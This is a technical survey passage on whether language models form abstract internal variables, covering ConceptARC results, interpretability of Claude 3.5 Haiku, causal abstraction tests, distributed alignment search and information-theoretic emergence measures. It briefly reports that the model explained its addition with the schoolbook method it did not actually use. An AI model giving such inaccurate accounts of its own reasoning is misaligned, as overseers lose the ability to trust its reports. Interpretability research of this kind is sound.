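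OpenAI's o3 produced the right grid for 75.6% of the puzzles, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The comparison is rough, because people saw coloured pictures and had no digits to mislead them, and the researchers could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave for correct grids. When o3 also received pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles but produced the right grid for only 29%. Accuracy therefore overstated o3's grasp of the concepts when it received no pictures and understated it when it did.

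In a follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. A solver that has the right rule and applies it reliably should solve all ten. Qwen3.5-27B, the best open-weight model they tested, solved at least one test grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Some of these failures could be slips in applying the right rule, and the leading commercial models are much stronger than Qwen3.5-27B.

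Mondorf and colleagues also trained a small network from scratch on the puzzles' own examples. It got all ten test grids right in 2% of the puzzles when trained with three examples per puzzle, and in 58% when trained with 24. We would expect this improvement if three examples often fit several rules and further examples rule out the wrong ones.

### Features shared across tasks and languages

Answers and stated rules are both outputs, so researchers have also looked for abstract structure inside the models. Mondorf and colleagues recorded Qwen3.5-27B's activity after it had read the examples for each puzzle. They measured how often two puzzles of the same kind had more similar activity than two of different kinds, where chance would give 50%. In the early layers, activity was most similar for puzzles with similar layouts. In later layers, it was most similar for puzzles that used the same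 operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects. The score peaked at 73.4% for the operation and 64.5% for the concept that the puzzle was designed to test.

Visual resemblance explains little of that peak, because the score for the operation fell only to 71.6% when Mondorf and colleagues compared visually similar puzzles. The model had grouped the puzzles by something more abstract than appearance, though not in the way the designers had chosen. The researchers did not alter this activity, so they can't say whether the model used it.

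In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight Anthropic model from 2024. They built a substitute for part of the network out of 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and traced how those features affected one another. They then tested the resulting explanations by changing features in the original model.

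In one experiment, Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Many of the same features were active in all three languages, including some that represented smallness and some that represented the request for an opposite. Other features tracked the language. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features with "synonym" features taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in whichever language it was using. Replacing the "small" features with "hot" features in the same way produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language. Swapping the language features changed only the language of the answer.

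The operation, the word and the language therefore behaved like three separate variables, each with the effect that the high-level description predicts. However, the changes had to be unnaturally strong, with the "synonym" features set to six times their usual activity. Across longer translated passages, the overlap in features between languages was greatest in the middle layers, and greater in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model. English still had a special position, with more direct connections from the shared features to English words than to words in other languages.

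The model used a less familiar kind of abstraction for arithmetic. To add 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the sum as roughly 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Each result is a coarse summary of the two numbers and is not enough alone. Together they give 95, because that is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The method works as long as the estimate is less than five away from the true sum.

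When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying the 1. It probably learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. This also weakens the evidence from stated rules in the ConceptARC study. Beger and colleagues found the rules matched the grids in over 90% of the cases they checked, but a model can state a rule that matches its answer without having used that rule to find it.

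The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one example, a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model could work out the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore represented an arithmetic step that the model could use in very different settings.

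These examples show that such features exist, but not how common they are. Lindsey and colleagues chose successful cases, and estimate that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Models can also use abstract steps and shortcuts together. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model partly went through a representation of Texas, but it also had a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. Replacing the representation of Texas with one of California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

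### Capability and intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues argue that only internal evidence of this kind can establish emergence in a language model. They list five conditions, and consider the word appropriate when at least some of them hold:

| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new organisation with a shorter description |
| Criticality | A rapid change, like a phase transition, produces such an organisation |
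| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more efficiently |
| Novel bases | The system discovers a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities |
| Generalization | Abilities that arise from one task help with different ones |

Krakauer and colleagues ask for coarse-grained variables inside the network because of how language models acquire their abilities. Large-scale order in a fluid arises from molecules that follow simple rules, whereas training adjusts each of a language model's parameters using an enormous body of text that already contains much of what people know. The model could therefore perform well by absorbing the structure in that text piece by piece, without forming a compact summary. They regard the Othello model's internal representation of the board as a possible example of such a summary, but doubt that it is compact enough.

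Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as using internal coarse-grainings to solve a broad range of problems. A calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt its method for one function to a new kind of problem. Physicists, by contrast, could take the idea of an inverse-square law from gravity and apply it to electric charge and sound. Emergent intelligence also means reaching solutions quickly and with little energy. They conclude that language models show emergent capability at best, and that emergent intelligence in them is unproven.

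The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku supports both sides of this argument. Features that work across languages, or in both sums and citations, are good evidence of compression and generalization. But Krakauer and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that the mechanisms behind even simple answers are hugely complex. The network contains some useful high-level variables, but a faithful account of how it answers one prompt is still very long.

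The requirement of efficiency is more open to dispute. Under this definition, a system that solved every open problem in mathematics very inefficiently might not count as intelligent. That is a choice about how to use the word "intelligent". Whether a model has found variables that remain reliable when conditions change does not depend on how much electricity it uses.

### What a new proof can establish

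Krakauer and colleagues were writing in 2025, before AI systems began to settle famous mathematical problems. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI proof that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the 1970s. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains what it says about the permanent, a quantity computed from a square table of numbers. The permanent has the same formula as the more familiar determinant, but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Determinants are fairly quick to compute. For the permanent of an n × n table, Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications must grow at least as fast as

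exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. Any fixed power of n, such as n^k, equals exp(k × log n), so this eventually exceeds every polynomial. Both proofs seem to compress the computation and then use diagonalization, a classic technique for constructing something that differs from every item on a list. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step.

The number of operations needed to multiply two n × n matrices grows roughly as n^ω, and OpenAI then proved that ω is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the answer was 2. A model that only repeated expert opinion would have favoured the wrong value.

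The models cannot have memorised these proofs, because none existed before. They cannot have found them by blind search either, since even a proof only 1,000 symbols long, written with 50 different symbols, is one of about 10^1699 possible strings. The models must have exploited regularities in mathematics that narrowed the search enormously. This is strong evidence that they generalised rather than relied on memorised examples.

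But a correct proof does not show which internal variables produced it. Lean would accept the same proof whether the model found it with a few general ideas or with many special techniques and many failed attempts. The written argument uses abstract concepts, but a correct explanation may not describe the computation behind it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition showed. To find out whether a model uses a concept such as diagonalization internally, researchers would need to alter its representation of that concept while it works on a proof, much as Lindsey and colleagues altered the representations of "opposite" and "synonym".

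Success on very hard problems also does not guarantee consistency on easy ones. Aaronson describes a new algorithm for finding the cheapest set of links that connects a network. The algorithm solved a problem that had been open for decades, and the researchers behind it credit the main ideas to GPT-6.2 Astra. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the same model had a family score of 98.3% on easy mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only about 90% on easy questions about pictures, space and everyday reasoning.

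## Testing a high-level description by intervening inside the network

A researcher might propose that a network adds three numbers by computing a + b and then adding c. Correct answers can't distinguish this from computing b + c first, because both methods give the same sum. To test the proposal, the researcher has to find the activity that supposedly represents a + b, change it, and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the features for "small" with those for "hot". Other researchers have developed this idea into a general method with a mathematical definition of success, and have found that a false description can sometimes pass the test.

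### What a probe can establish

Researchers often start looking for a + b with a probe. A successful probe proves only that a layer encodes a variable, not that the network uses it, as Huang and Chang found with their counting network.

Suppose a layer has three neurons that hold *a* + *b*, *c* and *a*. The next layer adds the first two and ignores the third. A probe can read *a* from the third neuron without error, but changing that neuron never changes the answer.

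A powerful probe may also do the work itself. A classifier that can add could find a + b in the raw input, before the network has computed anything. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, recall a long debate about how complex a probe should be. Some researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe can memorise, and others proposed reporting its accuracy alongside its complexity, but they never settled the question. A useful check is to train the same probe on the raw input, as Internò and colleagues did with the orbit model. (The inductive bias probe, despite its name, tests a model's answers after fine-tuning and does not read its activity.)

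### Matching interventions at two levels

Causal abstraction is a relation between a detailed, low-level model and a simpler, high-level one. It holds if intervening on the high-level model and on the matching parts of the low-level one gives matching results. In the coin game, for example, turning over one tail and then counting the heads gives the same number as counting the heads and then adding one.

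Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, write the condition as an equation that must hold for every input b and every intervention i:

τ(L_i(b)) = H_ω(i)(δ(b))

On the left, the low-level model L runs on input b with the intervention i, and τ translates its final state into high-level terms. On the right, δ translates the input, ω translates the intervention, and the high-level model H runs with both translations. Intervening in L and then translating the result must give the same result as translating first and then intervening in H.

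Researchers usually add a requirement about how the two levels line up, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) sets out. Each high-level variable gets its own group of low-level variables, with no overlap between groups, and a function that turns the group's values into the value of the high-level variable. This function may be many-to-one, which makes it a coarse-graining. An optional extra group contains the low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the high-level model. In a neural network, this extra group can be very large, and the high-level description implies that it makes no difference.

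### Swapping a partial sum

Nobody can try every possible intervention on a network, so in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger, Lu and colleagues used interchange interventions, which copy activity from one real run into another. To test the proposal that a network computes (a + b) + c, a researcher runs it on 1 + 2 + 3 (the base input) and on 4 + 5 + 6 (the source input). The researcher then repeats the base run, replacing the activity that supposedly holds a + b with the same activity from the source run. If the proposal is right, the network now computes 9 + 3, and its answer changes from 6 to 12.

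This pair of sums is a poor test on its own, because each number in the source is exactly three more than its counterpart in the base. Copying a + c or b + c would also give 12. The source 4 + 7 + 9 separates the possibilities:

| What the copied activity holds | Answer with source 4 + 5 + 6 | Answer with source 4 + 7 + 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |
| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 11 |
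| c | 9 | 12 |
| a + b | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| b + c | 12 | 17 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 20 |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer that the high-level model predicts:

IIA = (swaps with matching answers) / (all swaps tested)

The score depends on the choice of pairs. If the predicted answer stays the same in half of them, swapping activity that has no effect on the output will still score 50% in a network that solves the task. Geiger and colleagues therefore paid special attention to pairs for which the swap changed the output. The number of possible answers also matters, since guessing is right half the time on a yes-or-no question.

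### Finding a variable spread over many neurons

A network does not have to store a + b in a single neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons, one holding a + b + c and the other a + b − c, and the network takes its answer from the first. The neurons hold 6 and 0 on 1 + 2 + 3, and 15 and 3 on 4 + 5 + 6. If the network runs on 1 + 2 + 3 and the first neuron's value is copied in from 4 + 5 + 6, the answer becomes 15. Copying the second neuron's value instead leaves the answer at 6. Neither swap gives 12, which is the answer when only a + b is replaced (4 + 5 + 3).

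However, half the sum of the two neurons is a + b, and half their difference is c. The researcher can therefore use these two quantities as new axes for the layer, set a + b to 9, keep c at 3, and convert back to neuron values. The neurons are then at 12 and 6, and the answer is 12.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), finds such axes automatically. Let h be the layer's activity in the base run and h_s its activity in the source run. The rows of a matrix R are k perpendicular directions of length one. The swap replaces h with

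h′ = h + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h)

which sets the activity along those k directions to its source value and leaves everything perpendicular to them alone. DAS starts from random directions. It then adjusts them by gradient descent to lower the cross-entropy between the network's answers after each swap and those of the high-level model. The network's own weights stay fixed. In the original method, the researcher chooses k, while a later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns it.

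The alignment map is the function that relates a network's activity to the high-level variables. In DAS it is a rotation of the layer's axes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the rotated activity as a set of separate subspaces, one for each high-level variable and one for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues found perfect alignments in two small experiments, one with a variable for whether two things were equal and the other with a variable for whether one word implied another. They could break the representation of implication down into representations of the individual words, so the network may have stored the words rather than the relation between them. They could not break down the representation of equality in this way.

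A description can score perfectly even if it includes a step the network never computes, because the rotation used in the test can add neurons' values together. Suppose three neurons in one layer hold a, b and c, and the next layer adds all three. The network never computes a + b separately, but a direction that weights the first two neurons equally passes every swap for a + b. Another direction passes every swap for b + c. The same network therefore perfectly fits both (a + b) + c and a + (b + c).

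### Partial scores in real language models

The results are usually less clear-cut in a trained language model. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers, until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10. They then used DAS to search each layer for each of the three numbers, the sum of each pair, and the total.

Up to the fourth layer, the researchers could locate each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could locate only the total. In the layers between, none of the pair sums was fully accurate, but a + b scored higher than the other two. This is probably because GPT-2 reads from left to right, so when it processes b, it can take a into account but not c. The only description that scored 100% in every layer was the trivial one, which states that the layer contains the total in some form without specifying how the network computes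 it.

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether a description is mostly right or completely misleading if 70% of swaps succeed. They let different descriptions apply to different inputs, and report how many inputs a non-trivial description covers at a given accuracy. In a logic task with 64 possible inputs, single descriptions covered about half of the inputs or fewer with no failed swaps, while one combination of descriptions covered 88%. However, each added description makes the whole account longer.

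*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of locating variables in several open-weight models, using only inputs that the model answered correctly. One test was whether models carry the one in two-digit addition. The base 17 + 25 requires carrying and the source 30 + 47 does not, so copying the carry variable from source to base should change the answer from 42 to 32. In Llama-3.1 8B, interventions using DAS produced the predicted answer 65% of the time in the best layer. Carrying the one is therefore at most a partial description of how the model adds, much as it was for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

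The scores were higher for multiple-choice science questions, where the variable was the position of the correct answer. In the best layer of the same model, DAS reached 84%, selected neurons 82%, and selected sparse autoencoder features 67%. Overall, Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features were no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage in this comparison because it builds its directions to make the swaps succeed, while a sparse autoencoder learns its features before anyone has proposed a high-level model.

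### Any algorithm can match any network

The general theory, which Geiger and colleagues set out in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), does not require a rotation. Sutter and colleagues asked what would happen if the alignment map could be any reversible function of a layer's activity. They proved that every algorithm for a task would then be an abstraction of every network that solves it, under the interchange interventions that researchers use in practice. The proof needs five assumptions:

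| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| One could list all possible inputs in order, even if the list never ends | True of text and digital images |
| No layer loses any information about the input | Almost certain for transformers with random initial weights, and roughly true in practice |
| In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible answer | Can fail in theory, but seems to hold for language models |
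| The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Necessary, since otherwise the two would differ even without a swap |

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. The inputs can be listed, so the patterns of activity that arise in a layer during normal runs can be listed too. There are far more real numbers than items on any such list, so the map can replace each pattern with a new set of numbers, each of which uniquely identifies the whole pattern. Since no layer loses information, any one of these numbers is enough to work out the input. The researcher can label one of them "a + b" because it determines a + b, along with everything else about the input.

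Suppose we now copy that number from the run on 4 + 7 + 9 into the run on 1 + 2 + 3. The resulting mixture does not correspond to any normal run, so the map can translate it into any unused pattern of activity. The mixture identifies both inputs, which is enough to work out that (a + b) + c should now give 14. By the third assumption, some pattern makes the network output 14, and the map translates the mixture into one of those. There are enough such patterns to give each mixture its own, which keeps the map reversible. Every swap succeeds because the correct answers are built into the map. If the label had been "b + c", the same construction would have chosen a pattern that gives 17.

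Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting, and the theorem does not guarantee that training can find such a map. They therefore trained a reversible neural network as the alignment map for Pythia language models, using sentences such as "Anna and Tom found a key. Tom gave it to", where the next word should be "Anna". The high-level algorithm has one internal variable, for which of the two people is giving.

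The swaps succeeded 100% of the time in models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models had learned nothing and could not do the task. The theorem assumes that a model can do the task, so this result goes beyond it. A random network still passes on information about its input. The map could extract that information and find activity that produced the right name, so the score measured the map's capacity rather than anything the model had learned.

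Researchers who restrict the map may miss variables that the network stores in a complicated way, but removing the restriction can lead them to find variables that are not there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

Training reduced how complex the map had to be. For the model with 410 million parameters, a map with eight layers worked almost perfectly at every stage of training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. A rotation's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end. A simple map that works on the trained model and fails on the untrained one is therefore better evidence than a perfect score with a complex map. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Even the rotation sometimes scored higher on the task than the model, so it may have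 contributed something the model hadn't learned.

### Restricting the map

One response to the dilemma is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. Some evidence suggests that this restriction would not miss much. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly. Nanda and colleagues also showed that a linear probe could recover the Othello board, which had seemed to need a non-linear one, if the discs were described as "mine" and "yours". But researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences, so a linear map could miss a real variable in some networks.

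A linear map can also find a variable that the network does not use. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features into a "parasite feature" that imitates the proposed variable. More flexible maps increase this risk. In one example, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Finding a parasite feature does not prove that the proposed variable is absent, since the model could still represent it non-linearly.

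The two-neuron network above illustrates the danger in a simple case. Its answer comes only from the neuron that holds the total. The rotation used the other neuron only to work out how far to move the total. Copying the neurons one at a time reveals that the network ignores the second, because copying it never changes the answer. The swap made it look as if the network had added a and b but not yet c, when it had already added all three. Still, the swap satisfies the definition of causal abstraction exactly. Sutter and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether similar cases are illusions, partly because they define causes differently.

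Another check is to test the map on new inputs. A map that has found how the model represents the giver should work regardless of who the giver is. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. Mueller and colleagues similarly use new names and objects in a private test set. But new inputs do not rule out every false match, because Sutter and colleagues' maps did work on new combinations of familiar names.

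None of these restrictions guarantees a unique answer. According to Sutter and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) had already shown that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it.

### Disturbing the parts left out

A description can also fail because of something it leaves out. Swaps of a + b may all succeed even though another part of the network, which the description treats as irrelevant, also influences the answer. The swaps won't reveal that influence if that part stays constant during the test.

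Tests for such errors are hard to evaluate on a trained network because nobody knows the correct description. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used ten systems with well-established high-level descriptions, including a gas described by the gas laws, predators and prey described by population equations, and the 6502 microprocessor described by its logic gates. The only neural network was a transformer whose weights came from compiling a short sorting program. For each system, they also wrote false descriptions and checked whether each of more than thirty measures distinguished these from the true one.

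Measures of whether a high-level description fits a network fall into four families. Observational measures compare outputs, functional measures compare how outputs respond to inputs, and information-theoretic measures, which include probing accuracy, compare what information the internal states contain. Causal measures compare the effects of interventions. Only the causal measures reliably distinguished true descriptions from false ones, and only when the test also disturbed variables the description left out.

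Their own measure, the causal abstraction error (CAE), averages the mismatch between the two models over many random interventions:

CAE = average of D( H(Y | do ν), τ(L(Y | do μ)) )

Here ν sets one or more high-level variables to chosen values, and μ is a corresponding low-level intervention. "Do" means the intervention overrides whatever would normally determine those variables. Y stands for the high-level variables being compared, and D measures how far apart the two results are. A perfect description has an error of zero. In some trials, μ also replaces the unmapped variables with random values. The high-level model predicts that this has no effect, so any effect increases the error.

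One of their controlled cases shows why this step matters. In the description, an input X sets M, and M sets the output Y, with every variable equal to 0 or 1. The real system has two further variables, a and b, and Y is 1 if M is 1 or if a and b differ. As long as a and b are equal, the description's error is zero. If each trial sets M, a and b at random and D counts mismatches, the description predicts Y incorrectly whenever M is 0 and a and b differ. This happens in a quarter of trials, so the error is 0.25. Setting a and b to the same new value would not reveal this error, so the test has to vary them independently.

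Méloux and colleagues built six such cases, and their error measure detected the false description in all six. When they left the unmapped variables undisturbed, the measure missed both this backup path and a hidden resource that affected the number of prey. Interchange intervention accuracy detected only two of the false descriptions.

One of its misses follows from how swaps work. The real system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the false description has m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. Copying m from a run with x = 5 gives z = 13 in both, and every other swap also gives matching results. Setting m to 6 directly gives 9 in the real system and 7 in the description. But the two versions of m differ only in scale, and a neural network's activity has no natural units, so a researcher might reasonably treat them as the same variable.

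Other results for interchange accuracy are harder to explain. In one case, the description was wrong only about a value of M that never occurs in normal runs. Copying activity between normal runs should miss this error, yet Méloux and colleagues report that interchange accuracy detected it. In another, the description wrongly left out m's effect on y. Swapping m should expose this error, yet the measure missed it. Their version of the measure may therefore differ from the usual one, so its low score is weak evidence against ordinary interchange interventions.

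The argument for disturbing unmapped variables is stronger, because the backup path shows why it is necessary. But only two of the ten main systems had unmapped variables, so the evidence comes mostly from those two and the controlled cases. Disturbing these variables can also raise the error of a correct description, as it did in one controlled case where the random values sometimes pushed the system into unusual states. Méloux and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently contrived alignment map could still pass, since their measure doesn't test whether the map it is given is reasonable.

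About 30 interventions were usually enough to distinguish true from false descriptions, although the gas needed more. The number needed depends on how often the false description fails. If it fails in one intervention in ten, 30 random interventions have a 96% chance of including at least one failure. If it fails in one in a hundred, the chance is 26%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 interventions. If a network usually follows a simple rule but sometimes takes a shortcut, a small test could easily miss the shortcut.

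### A procedure for testing a description

These results suggest a sequence of steps for testing a high-level description of a network. Each one guards against a different false result:

| Step | False result it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| Write down rival descriptions first, and choose inputs for which their predictions differ | Accepting a + b when a + c or b + c fits equally well |
| Check that the network solves the task on these inputs | Explaining an ability that the network does not have |
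| Use a probe only to decide where to look, then intervene | Mistaking encoded information for information the network uses |
| Start with the simplest alignment map, and report how accuracy changes as the map becomes more complex | Crediting the network with work that the map does |
| Repeat the search on a copy of the network with random weights | Finding an algorithm in a network that has learned nothing |
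| Test the map on new names, numbers or objects | Accepting a map that has memorised its training examples |
| Change the parts of the proposed variable one at a time | Mistaking a parasite feature, or several separate variables, for the proposed one |
| Disturb everything the description leaves out, both separately and in combination | Missing a hidden influence or a backup path |
| Run enough interventions to catch the rarest error that matters | Accepting a description that fails only occasionally |

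## Measuring emergent variables with information theory

An intervention test can confirm that a high-level description fits a network, but it does not measure whether the description adds anything to the detailed one. Some researchers have proposed scores for this based on mutual information. The mutual information I(A; B) is how much learning A reduces the uncertainty about B, usually measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The scores compare how well a macro-variable predicts the future with how well the detailed description or its separate parts do.

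### Effective information

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued in 2013 that causes can be stronger in a coarse description than in the detailed one beneath it, which they called causal emergence. Their measure of strength is effective information. Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, describes how to calculate it. Set the system to each of its states equally often, let it run for one step, and find the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that followed:

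EI = I(X_now; X_next), with every value of X_now equally likely

The score is high if each state leads reliably to one next state and different states lead to different ones.

Take a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to any of those three with equal probability. State 4 always stays put. If we set each state a quarter of the time, all four are equally likely to come next, so the uncertainty about the next state is 2 bits. Knowing that the present state is 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely possibilities, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that it is 4 leaves none. The effective information is therefore

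EI = 2 − 0.75 × log₂ 3 ≈ 0.81 bits.

Merging states 1 to 3 into one macro-state leaves two states, each of which is always followed by itself. Knowing the present state therefore removes the whole 1 bit of uncertainty about the next. The coarse description scores 1 bit and the fine one 0.81 bits, which is a case of causal emergence.

A bad grouping lowers the score. If states 1 and 2 form one macro-state and states 3 and 4 the other, the effective information is only 0.08 bits, because states 3 and 4 behave differently. The original theory selects the grouping with the highest score, but the search soon becomes impractical as the number of states grows. Four states can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975, and twenty in more than 50 trillion.

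### Where the extra information comes from

It may seem impossible for a summary to be more informative than the details it summarises. *Emergence as the conversion of information* sets out the reductionist argument that compression can lose information or preserve it, but never add any. In the four-state example, the extra 0.19 bits come from a change in the interventions. Setting the four states equally often puts the system in the group of three 75% of the time, while setting the two macro-states equally often puts it there only 50% of the time. When both descriptions face the same interventions, they tie:

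| Time in states 1 to 3, and in state 4 | Four separate states | States 1 to 3 merged |
|---|---|---|
| 75% and 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

(In the second row, the 50% is split evenly among states 1 to 3.) A coarse description can't do better than this, because its mutual information can never exceed that of the fine description under the same interventions.

Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, acknowledge that some critics have objected to the assumption of equally likely interventions, and that others have suspected that effective information captures how good an explanation is rather than real causation. To test whether causal emergence was a quirk of one measure, they examined more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, statistics, psychology and genetics, and found cases of it with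 all of them. However, they proved that these measures are built from the same few ingredients, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a dozen unrelated results would be.

Maximising effective information can also select a description that discards useful detail. Suppose state 3 now moves to state 4 one time in ten, and otherwise behaves as before. The fine description scores 0.73 bits and the merged one 0.89, so maximising effective information still favours the merged one. But the merged description always gives the system a 3% chance of leaving the group, when the true chance is 10% from state 3 and zero from states 1 and 2. The macro-state is not enough for the best possible forecast, unlike the number of heads in the coin game. According to *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026), later work addressed this kind of distortion by also requiring the macro-states to predict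 the micro-states to a set accuracy.

### Hoel's revision

In the 2025 revision, Hoel replaced effective information with two simpler quantities. The sufficiency of a cause is the probability that its effect follows. Its necessity is one minus the probability that the effect follows from some other cause. For example, the temperature of a room is necessary for a thermostat to read 20°C, but the exact positions of the particles in the room are not, because many other arrangements would give the same reading.

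The new score is the average sufficiency plus the average necessity, minus one. In the four-state example, the fine description has an average sufficiency of 0.50 and an average necessity of 0.83, so it scores 0.33. The merged description scores 1. Hoel also uses an entropy-based version, which equals the old effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ n for n states. On that version, the fine description scores 0.41 and the merged description scores 1.

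Dividing by the maximum reveals causal emergence that the old measure missed. Suppose eight states form two groups of four, and each state moves to any member of its own group with equal probability. Effective information is 1 bit whether or not the groups are merged, so there is no causal emergence under the original theory. Merging raises the entropy version of the new score from 0.33 to 1. Hoel also discards groupings that misrepresent the system's behaviour over time, which should exclude the merged description when state 3 leaks into state 4.

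The revision no longer needs equally likely interventions to find causal emergence. Hoel still recommends them because without them, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms each contains. If the four-state system spends 75% of its time in the group of three under both descriptions, the merged one still scores higher, with 1 versus 0.33 on the first version and 0.81 versus 0.41 on the second.

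But the second pair of scores comes from dividing the same 0.81 bits by 1 and by 2. The first pair differs because it is easier to predict which group the system will be in than which state. The revision therefore answers the objection about interventions better than it answers the suspicion that the gain comes from the measure. In Hoel's view, a higher level contributes precisely by reducing uncertainty about causes and effects. A critic could reply that the coarse description scores better because groups are easier to predict than states.

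Hoel's revision also allows several levels to contribute. It merges states step by step and records how much each step adds to the score. In the published version, *Quantifying emergent complexity* (2026), a system that gained mostly from the final merger had an "emergent complexity" of 1.67 bits, and a similar system with more structure at intermediate levels had 2.56 bits. The preprint gave 2.07 bits for the second system. The result depends on the order of the mergers, and Hoel has not yet found a way to combine all the possible orders.

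### Comparing the whole with its parts

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, proposed a different criterion, which compares a macro-variable V with the system's individual units:

Ψ = I(V_now; V_next) − [I(X₁; V_next) + I(X₂; V_next) + … + I(X_n; V_next)]

The first term measures how much information V gives about its own future. Each term in brackets measures how much information the present state of one unit, taken alone, gives about V's future.

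One of their examples is a row of random zeros and ones. At each step the system redraws the whole row, but usually preserves its parity, which is whether the number of ones is odd or even. If it preserves parity 90% of the time, the present parity provides 0.53 bits of information about the next one. A single digit provides none, because the row's parity is equally likely to be odd or even whatever that digit is. Ψ is therefore 0.53 bits.

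Synergy is information that parts provide only together. Mediano, Rosas and colleagues (2021), in *Greater than the parts*, compare it to seeing with two eyes. Either eye can see colour, so that information is redundant, but stereo depth requires both. In their theory, a system can have a causally emergent variable only if its parts have synergy about the future.

A positive Ψ establishes emergence in this sense, but a negative Ψ is inconclusive, because the sum counts shared information once for every unit that carries it. For example, suppose each of a network's 500 units holds two binary digits. The first digit is the same in every unit and never changes. The second digits change randomly at every step, but their overall parity stays the same. If V records the shared digit and the parity, it provides 2 bits about its own future. Each unit provides only 1 bit about V's future, the shared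 digit, so the sum is 500 and Ψ is −498, even though V contains one emergent bit, the parity. Units in a large network usually carry a lot of overlapping information, so Ψ is usually negative.

In *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026) add back the information that the sum overcounts. Their simplest correction adds n − 1 times the information that all n units share. In the example above, this adds 499 bits and gives the right answer of 1. Real units also share information in smaller groups, and correcting for those takes many more calculations.

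Redundancy also affected the original tests. Rosas and colleagues simulated flocks of ten birds and used the flock's centre as V. Ψ was positive only when the birds moderately avoided each other. When they avoided each other strongly, the flock broke up and its centre became hard to predict. The centre was easy to predict with no avoidance, but the birds carried so much of the same information that Ψ was negative.

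The criterion also depends on what counts as a part. A rotation like those in distributed alignment search can place a variable that is spread over many neurons on a single new axis. If the new axes count as the parts, Ψ cannot be positive, even though the network's computation has not changed. Mediano and colleagues accept this, since their theory is about the relation between a whole and its parts. They also explain that a score calculated from ordinary observations describes prediction, and that a causal interpretation generally requires interventions. Like a successful probe, a high Ψ from recorded activity therefore does not prove that the network uses the variable.

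### Early work on neural networks

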